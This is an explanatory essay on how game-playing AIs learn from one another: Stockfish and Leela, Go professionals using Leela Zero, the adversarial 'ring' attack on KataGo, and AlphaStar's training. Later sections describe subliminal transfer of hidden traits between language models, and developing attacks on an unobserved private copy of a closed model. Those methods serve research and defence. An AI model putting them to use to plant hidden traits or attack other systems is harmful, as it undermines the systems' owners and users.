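Stockfish won the first three of these finals before it used any of Leela's data, and the first before it had a neural network, so learning from Leela cannot be the whole reason it wins. Its average score rose from about 54 in those three finals to about 56 in the next seven, but the organisers changed the hardware during this period, so the rise is only weak evidence that Leela's data helped. A score of 57.5 corresponds to a lead of about 53 Elo points.

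The obvious alternative explanation is hardware, since the two engines run on different kinds of chip. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, asked whether it was fair to set 512 processor threads against Leela's eight graphics cards. Other engine programmers replied that, if anything, the arrangement favours Leela. Jonathan Rosenthal put the rated power of the graphics cards at 4,600 watts, against 720 for Stockfish's processors. Andrew Grant, who works on the competing engine Torch, pointed out that Leela had fallen from first place to fifth in the rapid events of Chess.com's championship, where the hardware had stayed the same for years. Grant's evidence is better than the wattage comparison because it shows that other engines' software improved faster than Leela's.

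The two engines now seldom disagree much about a position. In one Season 27 game, Stockfish rated a position as winning while Leela rated it as nearly level, but *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) calls such large differences "quite rare" in recent finals. This convergence would be expected if Stockfish had learned to evaluate positions as Leela does, but also if both engines were becoming more accurate. When their evaluations agree, the engine that looks further ahead has the advantage.

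Leela missed the final in 2026. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports that it came third in the qualifying division with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and a newcomer called Reckless with 34. Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the final. Reckless had first applied to the championship in August 2024. Its creator, Arseniy Surkov, says in Chessdom's *Interview with Arseniy Surkov, author of Reckless* that he had studied Stockfish's search closely, and one of his co-authors is a prolific Stockfish contributor. According to *Chess engine Reckless 0.5.0* (2024), the first Reckless network learned only from the engine's own games. Reckless may have used other data since, but it seems to have got a good search from Stockfish's published code, something Stockfish could not get from Leela's data.

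### Copying Stockfish without its search

DeepMind's 2024 experiment took the opposite approach, with Stockfish as the teacher and a student that did not search. Ruoss and colleagues collected about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games on Lichess. They gave Stockfish 16 a twentieth of a second to evaluate each legal move in each position, which produced the 15.3 billion evaluations mentioned earlier. Their largest network had 270 million parameters, or learned numbers. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

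This network earned its grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against human players. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish and 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. Memorization cannot explain this result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

The student still fell well short of its teacher, and making it bigger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but roughly doubling the size after that added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether an even larger network would close the gap.

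The network saw only the current position, so it could not tell when a move risked a draw by repetition. It also had trouble finishing won games. The researchers had divided the chances of winning into 128 bands, and in a crushing position several moves could fall into the top band. The network then could not rank a mate in three above a mate in five, and it could switch between plans until it drew or even lost. When its five best moves all had a winning chance above 99%, the researchers checked with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice among them, so the rating of 2895 includes some help from Stockfish.

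The network's rating was much lower against other programs than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to finish winning them, and that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. They also suggest that the ratings of people and programs on Lichess may not be comparable.

This student may have learned indirectly from DeepMind's own work, because Stockfish's developers had been using data from Leela, the rebuild of AlphaZero, since 2021. Ruoss and colleagues describe Stockfish's network as trained on an older Stockfish's evaluations, but that was true of the earliest networks.

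### Who may train on whose engine

Leela Chess Zero publishes its data under the Open Database License, which allows anyone, including Stockfish, to use it. When Stockfish adopted its first network trained on that data, the Leela team wrote in *The importance of open data* (2021) that it was very pleased and had always meant the data to be "open and available to everyone to use". By contrast, companies that sell access to language models generally have contracts that forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs.

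CCRL, a group of volunteers who publish chess engine ratings, was less pleased than Leela's team and had to decide whether to test Stockfish 14. One of the volunteers, Graham Banks, wrote in July 2021 that for the time being CCRL tested only engines whose networks had "trained on their own games". In the argument that followed, recorded in the TalkChess forum thread *Stockfish 14 release round the corner* (Kappe, 2021), critics accused Banks of a double standard, since CCRL had already tested engines that used Stockfish's data and one that used a Leela network. Another participant thought CCRL would face complaints whatever it did, and preferred the approach of Stefan Pohl, a tester who accepts every engine and so never has to investigate where its data came from. The refusal did not last, and a list that CCRL (2025) computed in November 2025 has Stockfish 17.1 in second place, nine points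 behind Torch.

The case for a strict rule is that a championship should compare its entrants' work. The International Computer Games Association, which runs the World Computer Chess Championship, requires "original work". In *Would the ICGA have accepted today's NNUE engines?*, a thread opened by Birchfield, the programmer H. G. Muller explains that entrants may not use code or opening books derived from a competitor's entry without that competitor's permission. Muller calls training on another engine's games "a muddy issue", and compares a network to a finished program and its training data to the source code. By that analogy, organisers who doubt a network's originality could ask for the data and check whether training on it produces the same network.

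Muller also sees that this is difficult, because if the data is a list of positions and scores, nothing in it shows which engine produced the scores. Organisers could look for the same pairs in another engine's training data, but they might miss a developer who had queried that engine on new positions.

The argument against a strict rule is that every engine borrows. Birchfield points out that several leading engines had copied the code that runs Stockfish's network and others had adopted its design, so the standards of ten years earlier would have excluded most of the field. Srdja Matovic, another participant, saw little difference between using an idea from a paper and using one from published code. TCEC largely stayed out of the question. Its rules for the 2020–21 season, which Birchfield reproduces in *TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training*, do not mention originality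 or training data.

The fiercest dispute was over credit and code. In February 2021 the German company ChessBase released Fat Fritz 2 for €99.90 and advertised it as the new number one engine. In Lichess' *Fat Fritz 2 is a rip-off*, open-source chess organisations replied that the engine was Stockfish with a different network and trivial changes, such as a new name and author. They added that its network copied Stockfish's design except for the layer sizes, that ChessBase had compared it with an outdated version of Stockfish, and that independent tests found the current version stronger. They made similar complaints about two earlier engines by its developer, Albert Silver, both of which were Leela with a new network.

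ChessBase based its case on the network. It advertised a "massive new neural network" that Silver had trained with the original Fat Fritz, and credited him with starting almost from scratch. The network was new, and larger than Stockfish's. Training a Stockfish-type network with the help of a Leela-type engine was a reasonable idea, and Stockfish's own developers did much the same four months later. But the engine used Stockfish's search, and the evidence Lichess cites suggests that the new network added no strength.

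The open-source organisations did not object to copying or even to selling copies, since their licences allow both if the seller follows the terms. They asked ChessBase to be honest about what it was selling. ChessBase later removed the "number one" claim from its website. The Stockfish team sued ChessBase over the licence in July 2021, and they settled in November 2022.

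## Human professionals: watching a system compared with questioning it

Professional Go players could replay AlphaGo's games from March 2016, but they could not enter their own positions into a superhuman program until 2017. Researchers have used this delay to compare watching a system with questioning it. They found that professionals' moves improved little while the players could only watch and improved clearly once they could enter their own positions, although other things changed at about the same time. Two chess studies add evidence on practice against machines and on learning from well-chosen examples.

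### AlphaGo's games and Leela Zero's answers

AlphaGo's published games contained only the moves. When AlphaGo played a strange move, professionals argued over the reason, because the record did not show the continuation the program had predicted. With Leela Zero and an analysis tool such as Lizzie, a player could load a position from a recent game and see the program's candidate moves, its estimate of the chance of winning after each, and the continuation it predicted. A player who disagreed could try another move and see how the program would refute it.

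Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, examined 1.3 million moves from Korean professionals' games between January 2014 and March 2020. They ran Leela Zero on every position and computed what they call the Human-AI Gap:

gap = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If Leela Zero estimates a 56% chance after the move it would choose and 52% after the move the player made, the gap is 4 percentage points. The average gap over all moves was 3.5 points.

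The gap barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It narrowed markedly after Leela Zero's release on 25 October 2017, mostly in each player's first 50 moves. Moves 51 to 140 showed no visible improvement. Shin and colleagues suggest that positions at that stage may be too complex, and differ too much from game to game, for players to discover or learn new strategies.

This measure treats the program's judgement as correct, so a player who merely picked up its habits would seem to improve. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), a longer version of the study, reports two checks. Winners had smaller gaps than losers, 3.43 points against 3.88. One professional, who later admitted using a program during an online match, had an average gap of 1.02 points in that match and 2.35 in the rest of her career.

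Players in the army for South Korea's compulsory military service formed a comparison group. They mostly stayed on base without a powerful computer and could enter at most one tournament a month. Their gap stayed roughly flat. The table shows how much more the gap fell for players outside the army, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

| Period | What civilian players could use | Extra fall in the gap (points) | Margin of error |
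|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | AlphaGo's games | 0.08 | ±0.26 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | Open programs and analysis tools | 0.28 | ±0.18 |

Only the second figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. But the margin around the first figure includes the second, so the table alone cannot prove that questioning taught players more than watching did. The month-by-month results for civilian players are more persuasive, because most months after Leela Zero's release show a significant change, while most months before it do not.

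The dates also don't separate watching from questioning as clearly as the table suggests. Master's 60 online wins came in January 2017, and DeepMind released 50 of AlphaGo's games against itself that May, so professionals had only a few months with many of these games before Leela Zero appeared. Some of the later improvement may have come from slow study of those games. But the improvement was gradual, which is also what we would expect if questioning Leela Zero caused it, because Leela Zero started from random play and needed months of training to become strong.

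Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) also found a large improvement. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, they graded 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before open programs were available, the average move was 2.47 points worse than the program's best move. Afterwards, this gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Players chose the program's best move more often and made fewer errors of 10 points or more.

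Choi and colleagues date the change from the release of Leela, a free program that preceded Leela Zero. *Computers and chess masters*, an analysis of elite chess players that also discusses the Go research, puts that release in early 2017, around the time of Master's 60 games. Choi and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that professionals learned from AI, but weaker evidence on whether they learned by watching Master's games or by questioning Leela.

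### Memorised openings, young players and extra practice

The simplest alternative explanation is that professionals memorised the programs' opening moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, using KataGo to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply. They treat the events of 2016 and 2017 as a single change, so the study does not separate the effect of AlphaGo's games from that of the open programs.

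Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. Games that left known sequences sooner therefore scored higher, with a departure at move 10 scoring 50. After superhuman programs arrived, players left known sequences sooner, and their new moves were better. Before then, new moves had been 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the difference to 0.10 points.

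Shin and colleagues then looked for improvement that memorised moves could not explain:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left all known sequences, yet moves 21 to 50 had improved too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These had also improved.
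- They added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the record before 2016, so that a memorised program move would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

The first test is the least convincing, because analysis tools show several good moves and a player may have memorised one that KataGo ranks second. The improvement after move 20 is much harder to explain by memorisation. Players improved most early in the game, so memorised openings probably explain part of the gain, but not all of it.

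The arrival of stronger new players cannot explain the results of Shin and colleagues, who compared each player with his or her own earlier record. Choi and colleagues found larger gains among young players. Young players do improve with experience, but that should have raised the quality of play before 2017 as well. They may have gained more because they used the programs more.

A difference in practice is the hardest explanation to rule out, because players in the army lost training partners and tournaments as well as AI programs. Shin and colleagues checked players who had served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and found that service made no significant difference to the quality of their moves. That check used only 1,343 monthly averages, so it could have missed a small effect. Civilian players may also have trained more once they had a strong opponent always available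 at home.

### Chess computers as training partners

Chess players had such an opponent much earlier. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studies the chess computers that went on sale in Western Europe in 1977. Soviet players had practically no access to them until 1989, because Soviet industry did not make them and a Western embargo blocked imports. The study compares changes in players' ratings in the two regions, using more than 500,000 tournament games played by about 20,000 players from 1970 to 2000.

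Soviet and Western players' ratings followed the same trend before 1977. Western players pulled ahead while only they had the computers, and the difference disappeared after 1989. A general improvement in Western chess would not explain why the Soviet players then caught up, although the end of the Cold War also changed much else for them.

Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 Elo points, which gives a player an expected score of 51.6% against a former equal. That is an average over all players in the region, including those who never used a computer. A 1987 survey estimated that about 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million players had one, so the gain for actual users was probably larger.

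The computers helped only players weaker than the best model then on sale. They helped more in countries with few chess events, where human opponents were scarce. Players with access to the computers also entered fewer tournaments. Gaessler and Piezunka conclude that the computers substituted for human training partners. Extra practice therefore seems to have been one way the computers helped chess players.

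Chess computers were an imperfect substitute for human opponents. An opponent's blunder raised a player's chance of winning by about 32 percentage points without access to chess computers, but by about 30 with it. *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance?* (Gaessler and Piezunka) attributes this to the fact that the computers don't make the mistakes people make. Pilots who train against AI opponents (covered in a later section) could have the same problem.

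A chess computer answers whatever move its owner tries, so playing against one is a form of questioning. The study has no group that only watched. A later change in chess suggests that the quality of the answers also matters. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) finds that the best players improved markedly in the late 1990s, with personal computers and the internet, and again in the late 2010s, with engines based on neural networks. By then, players had been able to question superhuman engines for years, so better or less familiar answers are a likely cause of the second improvement.

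### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas inside AlphaZero that chess players did not already have. Its network turns each position into a long list of internal numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as a second list, v, that measures how strongly the idea is present in a position. They worked in five steps:

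1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These probably involve ideas that it learned late in training.
2. In each position, take the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and some inferior lines that it also examined.
3. Find the v with the smallest total size, Σ|vᵢ|, for which v·z is at least as high at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the inferior ones. Keeping the total small sets most entries of v to zero. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.
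4. Train an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that show the concept, and test it on others. The researchers required a student that agreed with AlphaZero on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions to begin with, a condition that eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
5. Discard concepts that patterns from human games describe as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games do. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

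Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They tried one set unaided, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried a new set on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
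| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work.

With so few puzzles, these gains are only suggestive. Nobody took the second set without first studying AlphaZero's answers, so that set may have just been easier. Schut and colleagues also point out that the lesson may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, though the researchers think players this experienced do so anyway. The grandmasters could not question AlphaZero, but they seem to have learned something from examples alone. The researchers had picked those examples for teaching, and included lines that AlphaZero had searched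 but not played. They suggest that future studies let players try their own moves against AlphaZero.

### What carries over to developers

A professional who uses Leela Zero to review a lost game learns in much the same way as a student trained with DAgger, a method in which an expert corrects the student's own play. Professionals could not get such corrections from AlphaGo's games, which contained only AlphaGo's positions. This part of the human evidence is the most likely to apply to machines, because imitation learning theory also predicts it.

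Shin and colleagues also conclude that professionals improved because the open programs revealed their "reasoning processes". The tools actually show candidate moves, winning chances and continuations, and players could have as many of these as they wanted. Players therefore gained a new kind of information and much more of it at the same time. A commenter on Karlsson's website argues that questioning a program may help mainly by supplying concentrated examples from which people learn patterns. If so, the human results are close to those for neural networks, which also learn faster from scores and from more examples.

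People and developers differ most in what they can do with a published method. The AlphaGo papers were enough for Tencent and Facebook to build strong programs, but professionals benefited only after programmers had turned the papers into software they could question. Instead of learning from a stronger system, a developer can also train a program through millions of games of self-play, more than any person has time to play. The Go studies therefore don't show that a rival developer without query access cannot make progress.

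The human gains also don't indicate how close a rival's machine could get, because people, unlike machines, cannot add search or a larger network to what they have learned. Professionals cut their shortfall per move by about 30% in the figures from Choi and colleagues, but they are still far weaker than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185.

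The grandmaster study also tested weaker versions of AlphaZero, which learned a concept much faster from positions that Schut and colleagues had chosen to illustrate it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of chosen positions, a weaker version handled the concept as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of its own training. But the researchers chose those positions using AlphaZero's internal numbers and its search, which DeepMind has not released, so an outside developer would have to find the most instructive questions by trial and error.

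## Shared weaknesses: the attack on KataGo

Someone who can query a system freely can look for its mistakes as well as copy its strengths. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in more than 97% of games, although a novice on their team could beat that opponent. The same attack works against several other Go programs, including some built separately. A developer with a close copy of a rival's system may therefore be able to find the original's weaknesses without using the original.

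### Training the attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, let their attacker submit any position to KataGo's network and read the answer, but not see the weights. The attacker was an adversarial policy, meaning one trained to make a particular opponent play badly. Its training followed AlphaZero's loop with four changes:

1. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo, which does not learn.
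2. It trains only on its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.
3. When its search reaches KataGo's turn, it takes the move from KataGo's network instead of its own.
4. The opponent gets harder in stages, from early KataGo networks to later ones, and then to the latest network with more and more search.

The first attacker exploited the way Go games end. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search often passed while it was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. The attacker won 99.9% of these games after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious flaw.

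### The ring trick

A player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The second attacker first places a small, apparently dead group in one part of the board. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves in one game the researchers analysed. KataGo could save the ring with simple moves, such as capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

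The table shows how often the attacker won as KataGo searched more. A visit is one simulation in the search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

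More search corrects some of KataGo's losing moves, but not all of them. In ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. In five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. Even 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

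Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. That is 14% of the compute the researchers estimated was used to train KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with about half the compute, already won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The attacker still played ordinary Go at a novice level, ranking around 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS.

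### People and other programs

People can learn the trick from game records. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, used it to win 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else ran. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Playing by hand, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was set to 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Tencent's Fine Art and Sai in the same way.

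The trained attacker did much worse against programs it was not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it was often wrong about these opponents' moves. Even so, the best human players almost never beat either program. Pelrine, who could adapt to Leela Zero as he played, beat it, which suggests that an attacker trained against Leela Zero would win far more than 6% of its games.

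### New attacks on each defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already in progress. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of its 400 games against the updated program with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

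Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- More training on ring positions. They attacked KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on such positions for much longer.
- Rounds of attack and defence. Nine times, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo.
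- A different type of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means that each layer combines information from neighbouring points. The researchers built a Go program around a transformer, in which any point can draw on information from any other, and trained it from scratch on its own games.

They then trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defended program | Type of attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute as a share of defender's |
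|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
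| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer was trained only briefly. It still reached the level of top human players with enough search.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separate attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the nine rounds also seem to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, since the undefended network beat the nine-round one in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting a program against one known attack takes little compute. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender.

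The gift attack exploits a different flaw. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer, in a comment on the researchers' post *Beyond the Board*, reported that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when that rule does. Search has to look only two or three moves ahead to find the mistake, so more search fixes this flaw more easily than the one involving the ring.

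A design that alternates convolutional and transformer layers looks more promising. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. It cut the attack's chance of success from 70% to 24% on 24 games that Wang and colleagues supplied. However, the test did not involve a newly trained attacker, and KataGo's first patch had also looked successful until Wang and colleagues trained one.

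*Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has misread complicated fights less often since it switched to transformers. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to attack the new network yet. Tseng and colleagues' result for their transformer is a reason to doubt that the switch alone will remove the ring flaw.

### Why separate programs share the flaw

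Inherited data can't explain every case of the shared flaw. ELF OpenGo and KataGo each trained without outside games, so neither can have inherited the flaw from the other. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also trained only on its own games. At 512 visits, it still lost 2.5% of its games against the original attacker, which had never played it before. Inheritance is possible for Leela Zero, which used data from ELF OpenGo's networks, because a program that trains on another's games might pick up its weaknesses.

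The evidence therefore favours the other explanation, that similar training produces the same flaw independently. David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that the flaw comes from the way a convolutional network passes information about liberties from stone to stone. On a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network cannot detect that it has already counted those liberties. A comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* describes this as double and triple counting. It adds that a correct method would be harder to learn, and that large rings are too rare in the training games to make learning it worthwhile.

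The transformer's failure shows that convolution cannot be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. But Ju and colleagues trained their 19-by-19 networks on a million human games, with no self-play, and the conventional network still had the 70% failure rate. Large rings are rare in human games too, so their rarity fits all of these cases. This rarity also helps explain why patches fail. KataGo's developer points out that fights around rings have an enormous number of variants, and that networks don't generalise well enough from ordinary fights to cover them.

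Shared training data still seems to affect whether an attack on one program works on another. Before KataGo's developers added ring positions, the original attacker also won all 50 games against a larger KataGo network that had learned from the same self-play games. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those two programs searched far more in their tests, but search is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because KataGo lost most of its games even at 10 million visits.

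An attack may not transfer well even between networks trained on the same games. The retrained attacker that won 47% of games against one patched KataGo network won only 13% against another with a different design. Its win rate against the old, unpatched KataGo also fell, from 97% to 56%. A copy is thus likely to have the same kind of weakness as the original, but an attack tuned to one may need more training to work on the other.

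### Hidden traits in language models

Language models can inherit traits through data that appears unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they trained a student model on only those numbers, it sometimes became fond of cats too.

Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, the trained networks that developers start from. Their explanation is that two models with the same starting weights store their abilities in the same places, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers pulls its weights towards the teacher's in general, including those that produce the trait.

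The cause of subliminal learning is in dispute. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method of adapting a model by training a small set of added weights. Researchers have found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and have also shown it in open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the effect in OpenAI's models.

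If the base-model condition holds, a company's own base model should not pick up hidden traits this way when trained on a competitor's answers. It can still learn faults visible in those answers. The risk of passing on hidden traits is greater among developers who start from the same open-weight model and train on one another's outputs.

### Attacking through a copy

Wang and colleagues warn that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. Players showed that this can work when they beat Fine Art, which Tencent has not released, with a trick they learned from KataGo. The attacker needed about a million training games, and its search queried KataGo's network throughout. A company that sells access to a model might notice so many queries or update the model before the attack was ready. A rival with a private copy can run the queries unobserved on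 a model that doesn't change.

The original's owner can do this too. The owner can obtain the copy if the copy's developer sells or releases it, and can otherwise use its own system as a stand-in. If the owner finds a flaw, it can train its own system against that attack without disclosing it, and the copy may remain vulnerable until its developer finds the same flaw. A distilled language model may also lack its teacher's safeguards, as a later section explains, and so have weaknesses the original does not.

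Neither side can be sure that an attack will carry over from one system to the other. The results in Go suggest that it probably will if the copy runs on the same weights, but may well not if a rival rebuilt the system from a published method. Trying the attack on the real target would show whether it works, but would also give the other side a chance to see it and train against it.

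## StarCraft and wargames: copying when information is hidden

Go and chess players see the whole board, so the record of a game shows everything they knew when they chose each move. Poker players hide their cards, and StarCraft players see only the parts of the map near their own forces. Someone who watches these games often can't tell what a player knew when choosing an action. Good players also vary their actions at random, so outsiders need many games to learn their habits. The developers who rebuilt AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, relied mainly on DeepMind's published method and on public records of human games.

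### Why bluffing is hard to copy

Suppose a poker hand has reached its last bet, with $100 in the pot, and a player bets $75. Her opponent can fold, or pay $75 for a chance to win $175. If a fraction f of her bets are bluffs, and a bluff always loses when the opponent calls, the opponent's average gain from calling is

175f − 75(1 − f)

This is zero when f is 0.30. If she bluffs more often than that, her opponent profits by calling every time. If she bluffs less often, the opponent can fold every time and her strong hands earn nothing extra. She should therefore bluff in 30% of these bets, with no pattern her opponent could detect.

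A rival who wants to learn this rate by watching needs a large sample. To estimate a rate p to within a margin m at 95% confidence, the number of observations is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.30 and m = 0.05, n is about 320. All of these bets have to come from the same situation, and the rival learns whether a bet was a bluff only if someone calls it. An opponent has to call about 57% of the time to make bluffing unprofitable, so the rival would have to watch about 565 bets to see enough of them called. A copy that still bluffed 35% of the time, 5 percentage points too often, would lose an average of $12.50 per bet to an opponent who always called.

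The missing cards are a bigger problem than the sample size. Once the five shared cards are face up in Texas hold'em, a player's own two cards could be any of 1,081 pairs. A student trained only on visible bets could learn how often a player bets, but not which hands she bets with. With query access, the rival could choose the cards and ask what the player would do. A rival who knows the theory doesn't need to watch, because the 30% follows from the sizes of the pot and the bet. Real poker has too many situations to solve by hand, but a program can approximate the answers through self-play.

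### Pluribus: a published method without the code

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built the poker program Pluribus at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook. In 2019 it beat top professionals at six-player Texas hold'em. At a dollar a chip, it would have won about $1,000 an hour, according to Facebook AI. Quartz reported that Darren Elias, one of the professionals who lost to it, noticed that it changed its strategy even with identical hands.

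The developers of Pluribus described their method in the journal *Science* but kept the code private. Brown told Business Insider that the company was worried about the effect on the poker community. New Atlas explains that the program could have won huge sums online. There may also have been a commercial reason. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Pluribus contains large parts of the technology and code that two companies founded by Sandholm had licensed exclusively from his laboratory.

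A lack of hardware would not have stopped a rival. Pluribus computed its basic strategy in eight days using 12,400 core-hours, about 1/1,200 of what Libratus, an earlier program from the same laboratory, had needed. At a few cents per core-hour, that would cost a few hundred dollars. Nobody seems to have measured whether withholding the code slowed other developers. It probably hindered would-be cheats, who would have had to write the program themselves, more than research laboratories that could work from the paper.

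### How AlphaStar learned

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, estimate that a player has about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

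Plain self-play works badly in this game. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, so it tends to drop them before it learns to use them. Strategies can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a program that plays only its latest self may go round the cycle without improving. AlphaStar's training deals with both problems:

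1. The network learns to predict human players' actions in 971,000 recorded games, or replays. It then trains further on 16,000 games won by very strong players. At this stage it already ranked above 84% of human players.
2. Reinforcement learning begins. The program often earns extra reward for following a building plan taken from a human game, and pays a penalty for straying from what the imitation network would do. Human strategies therefore stay in use long enough for the program to master them.
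3. The program plays in a league, a growing pool of frozen copies of itself and of other programs in training. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.
4. Some programs in the league, called exploiters, train only to find weaknesses in the others. They do the same job as the attacker that researchers trained against KataGo, but here the target keeps learning from its defeats.

AlphaStar's main programs play half of their games against past league members and meet the hardest ones most often. If w is the program's win rate against an opponent, the chance of choosing that opponent is proportional to (1 − w)^k, where k sets how strongly the choice favors difficult opponents. For example, if k is 2 and the program beats its three possible opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it will play them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games, respectively.

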